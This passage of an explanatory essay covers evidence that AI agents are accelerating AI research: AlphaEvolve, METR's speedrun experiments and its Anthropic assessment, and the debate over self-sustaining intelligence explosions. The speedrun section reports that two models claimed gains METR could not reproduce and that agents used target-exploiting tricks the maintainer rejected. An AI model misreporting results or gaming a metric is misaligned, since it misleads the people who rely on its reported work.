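Companies have also used agents to improve code that is expensive to run. AlphaEvolve, a system Google announced in 2025, has Gemini models propose programs and then varies the ones that score best. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. Google said this cut total training time by 1%, which is worth a lot of money at Google's scale. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

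Another system, TTT-Discover, beat the best human versions of a calculation used in AlphaFold by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed. By contrast, one of the largest gains on AlgoTune, which tests whether agents can speed up numerical programs, was a 142-fold speedup from replacing slow Python code with calls to a standard library. A large speedup can therefore simply reflect a poor starting program, as in the early speedrun records.

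In the nanoGPT speedrun, two of the records set with help from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Muon, a human invention, cut it by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better on problems with quick feedback, such as how to prompt a model, than on pre-training, where it can be expensive to learn whether a change works at scale.

### What a 1% gain costs

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value for smaller budgets and people for larger ones. If an agent can reach 60% of the improvements and finds those four times as fast as people do, the apple-picking model gives a horizon of 0.87 units. At that budget, either would leave 42% of the improvements unfound.

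Before measuring the horizon on the speedrun, METR had to estimate what human progress cost. Two prolific contributors recalled spending an average of 24 hours on each of six records, which together gave a 9.8% speed-up. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind other records and settled on 16 hours per 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

The estimated cost of a 1% gain hardly changed while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. By then each new record was only about 1% faster than the previous one, but research productivity barely fell over this last doubling in speed. The evidence is weak because it relies on people's memories and a language model's guesses, and METR doubts that the cost would stay level over a wider range. In the contest's first months, a 1% gain cost only about $200, largely because contributors were importing ideas that other people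 had paid to develop.

METR then gave six models up to about $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported progress that METR could not reproduce when it reran their programs. The two strongest models made real gains, though the horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Model | Speed-up after reruns | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 per 1% | Horizon at $10,000 per 1% |
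|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

These gains equal the improvement from one or two ordinary human records, in a contest that had taken about $250,000 of labour. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks that exploited the exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it. He also thought most of the changes would be less useful for other models.

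The agents' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so they slowed without reaching a clear ceiling. The test may understate what agents can do. Experiments took 70–90% of most budgets because METR gave each agent continuous access to 32 chips, which the agent probably used wastefully. The starting program already contained some improvements made by AI.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

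In all of these tests, the agent had a number to improve. OpenAI has published data on how often its models complete its researchers' own tasks, and Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, examined the figures in September 2026. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks would put that 80% length at about four hours for a model of that period, 16 times as long. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to fully explain it.

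However, an agent that needs help can still be useful. If it does six hours of work and a researcher corrects it in ten minutes, the agent hasn't completed the task autonomously, but it has still saved most of a day. Naam also notes that Anthropic reported its models collaborating on or leading more than 90% of its research tasks and completing none of them autonomously.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

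METR published evidence about this kind of assistance in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

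That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

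METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. On the central figures, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

Outsiders can't verify that share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a road map for going faster. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions another objection, that Anthropic's spending on compute has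 been growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were accurate, twelve times as much work would have only doubled progress, so the extra work would have had steeply diminishing returns or been limited by something else, such as compute for experiments. But the figure comes partly from informal polls, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

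METR learned that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, though there were some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The apple-picking model leaves out this assistance. Agents could therefore add only 1% to a mature speedrun by themselves while helping a company's researchers progress much faster. The index can't show whether those researchers were finding more refinements or better major ideas.

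### When progress would sustain itself

Better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* asks whether, once AI systems can do all of the research, this loop could overcome diminishing returns even if the number of chips stays fixed.

Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S then rises in proportion to efficiency A, and the growth equation becomes

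$$g_A = \frac{S^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Growth speeds up over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If r is below 1, efficiency still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
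|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |

With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months, which is impossible in practice. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that economic models make such growth look too easy, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always took three months, the loop could not keep getting shorter. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs.

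Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and they come from periods when people did the research. In Cunningham and Shetty's version of the condition, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of the length of task that agents can handle lets them find enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach. Progress could therefore speed up for a few generations, then stall when agents reach a level of difficulty with few improvements to find.

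### Whether the loop is far too weak

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. If strength means the further progress that each unit of progress produces, its current value is 0.1 to 0.2. An advance worth one doubling would then lead to at most 1.25 doublings in total, including the first. Naam still expects progress to be very fast compared with other technologies, and he says that better data or a conceptual breakthrough could change his estimate.

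*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out several sides of the dispute. One of Naam's arguments was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's later study of Anthropic is evidence against that, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures when Naam wrote. But Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, so it could have come from a new training method rather than from AI doing research.

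OpenAI's 15-minute figure is also weaker evidence against the loop than it first appears, because it shows that full automation had not arrived by July 2026, while Forethought's condition concerns what would happen after it arrives. Naam's more general argument, that automated researchers would face diminishing returns too, applies to that later period.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. He thinks both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and that a computer can check answers in both. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop. The comparison with mathematics is strongest for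 problems like the speedrun, where a test takes minutes. A change meant for the largest models may need an expensive training run to check, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that run.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated but argue that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their conclusion is compatible with METR's results, because a company can progress twice as fast while paying more than twice as much.

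In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that running more agents in parallel helps mainly by solving many problems sooner, but that on harder problems the gain from each additional agent often shrinks very quickly. He acknowledges that there is less experimental evidence on this than he would like. The apple-picking model gives the same result if every agent has the same reach, because a million copies would quickly empty the lower branches but could not reach the upper ones.

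### Limits from compute and data

AI agents increase the number of researchers, but with a fixed stock of chips they can't run more experiments. If researchers and compute contribute equally to research effort, the returns to researchers alone are half of r, so r would have to exceed 2 for the feedback loop to accelerate.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tested whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version of its model, researchers could readily substitute for compute. In a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold back progress however many researchers there were. Both versions fit the data despite their opposite implications, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

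Forethought points out that algorithms have become more efficient, so a laboratory can run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips. This helps with changes that researchers can test in small models. It helps less with improvements like the transformer, whose benefits depend on scale and may look smaller in small tests. Relying on small experiments could therefore lead agents to pursue refinements that show up at small scale rather than the kinds of changes that mattered most in the past.

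Data may be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI systems can already write mathematics problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and train on them. The article suggests that early self-improvement will be easiest in fields like code, where checking takes little effort, and that learning from far fewer examples will probably take a new paradigm.

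*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that no significant limit from algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would stop further progress at Anthropic over the following twelve months. METR was not confident in this assessment, and it had changed its mind about particular limits several times as new information arrived.
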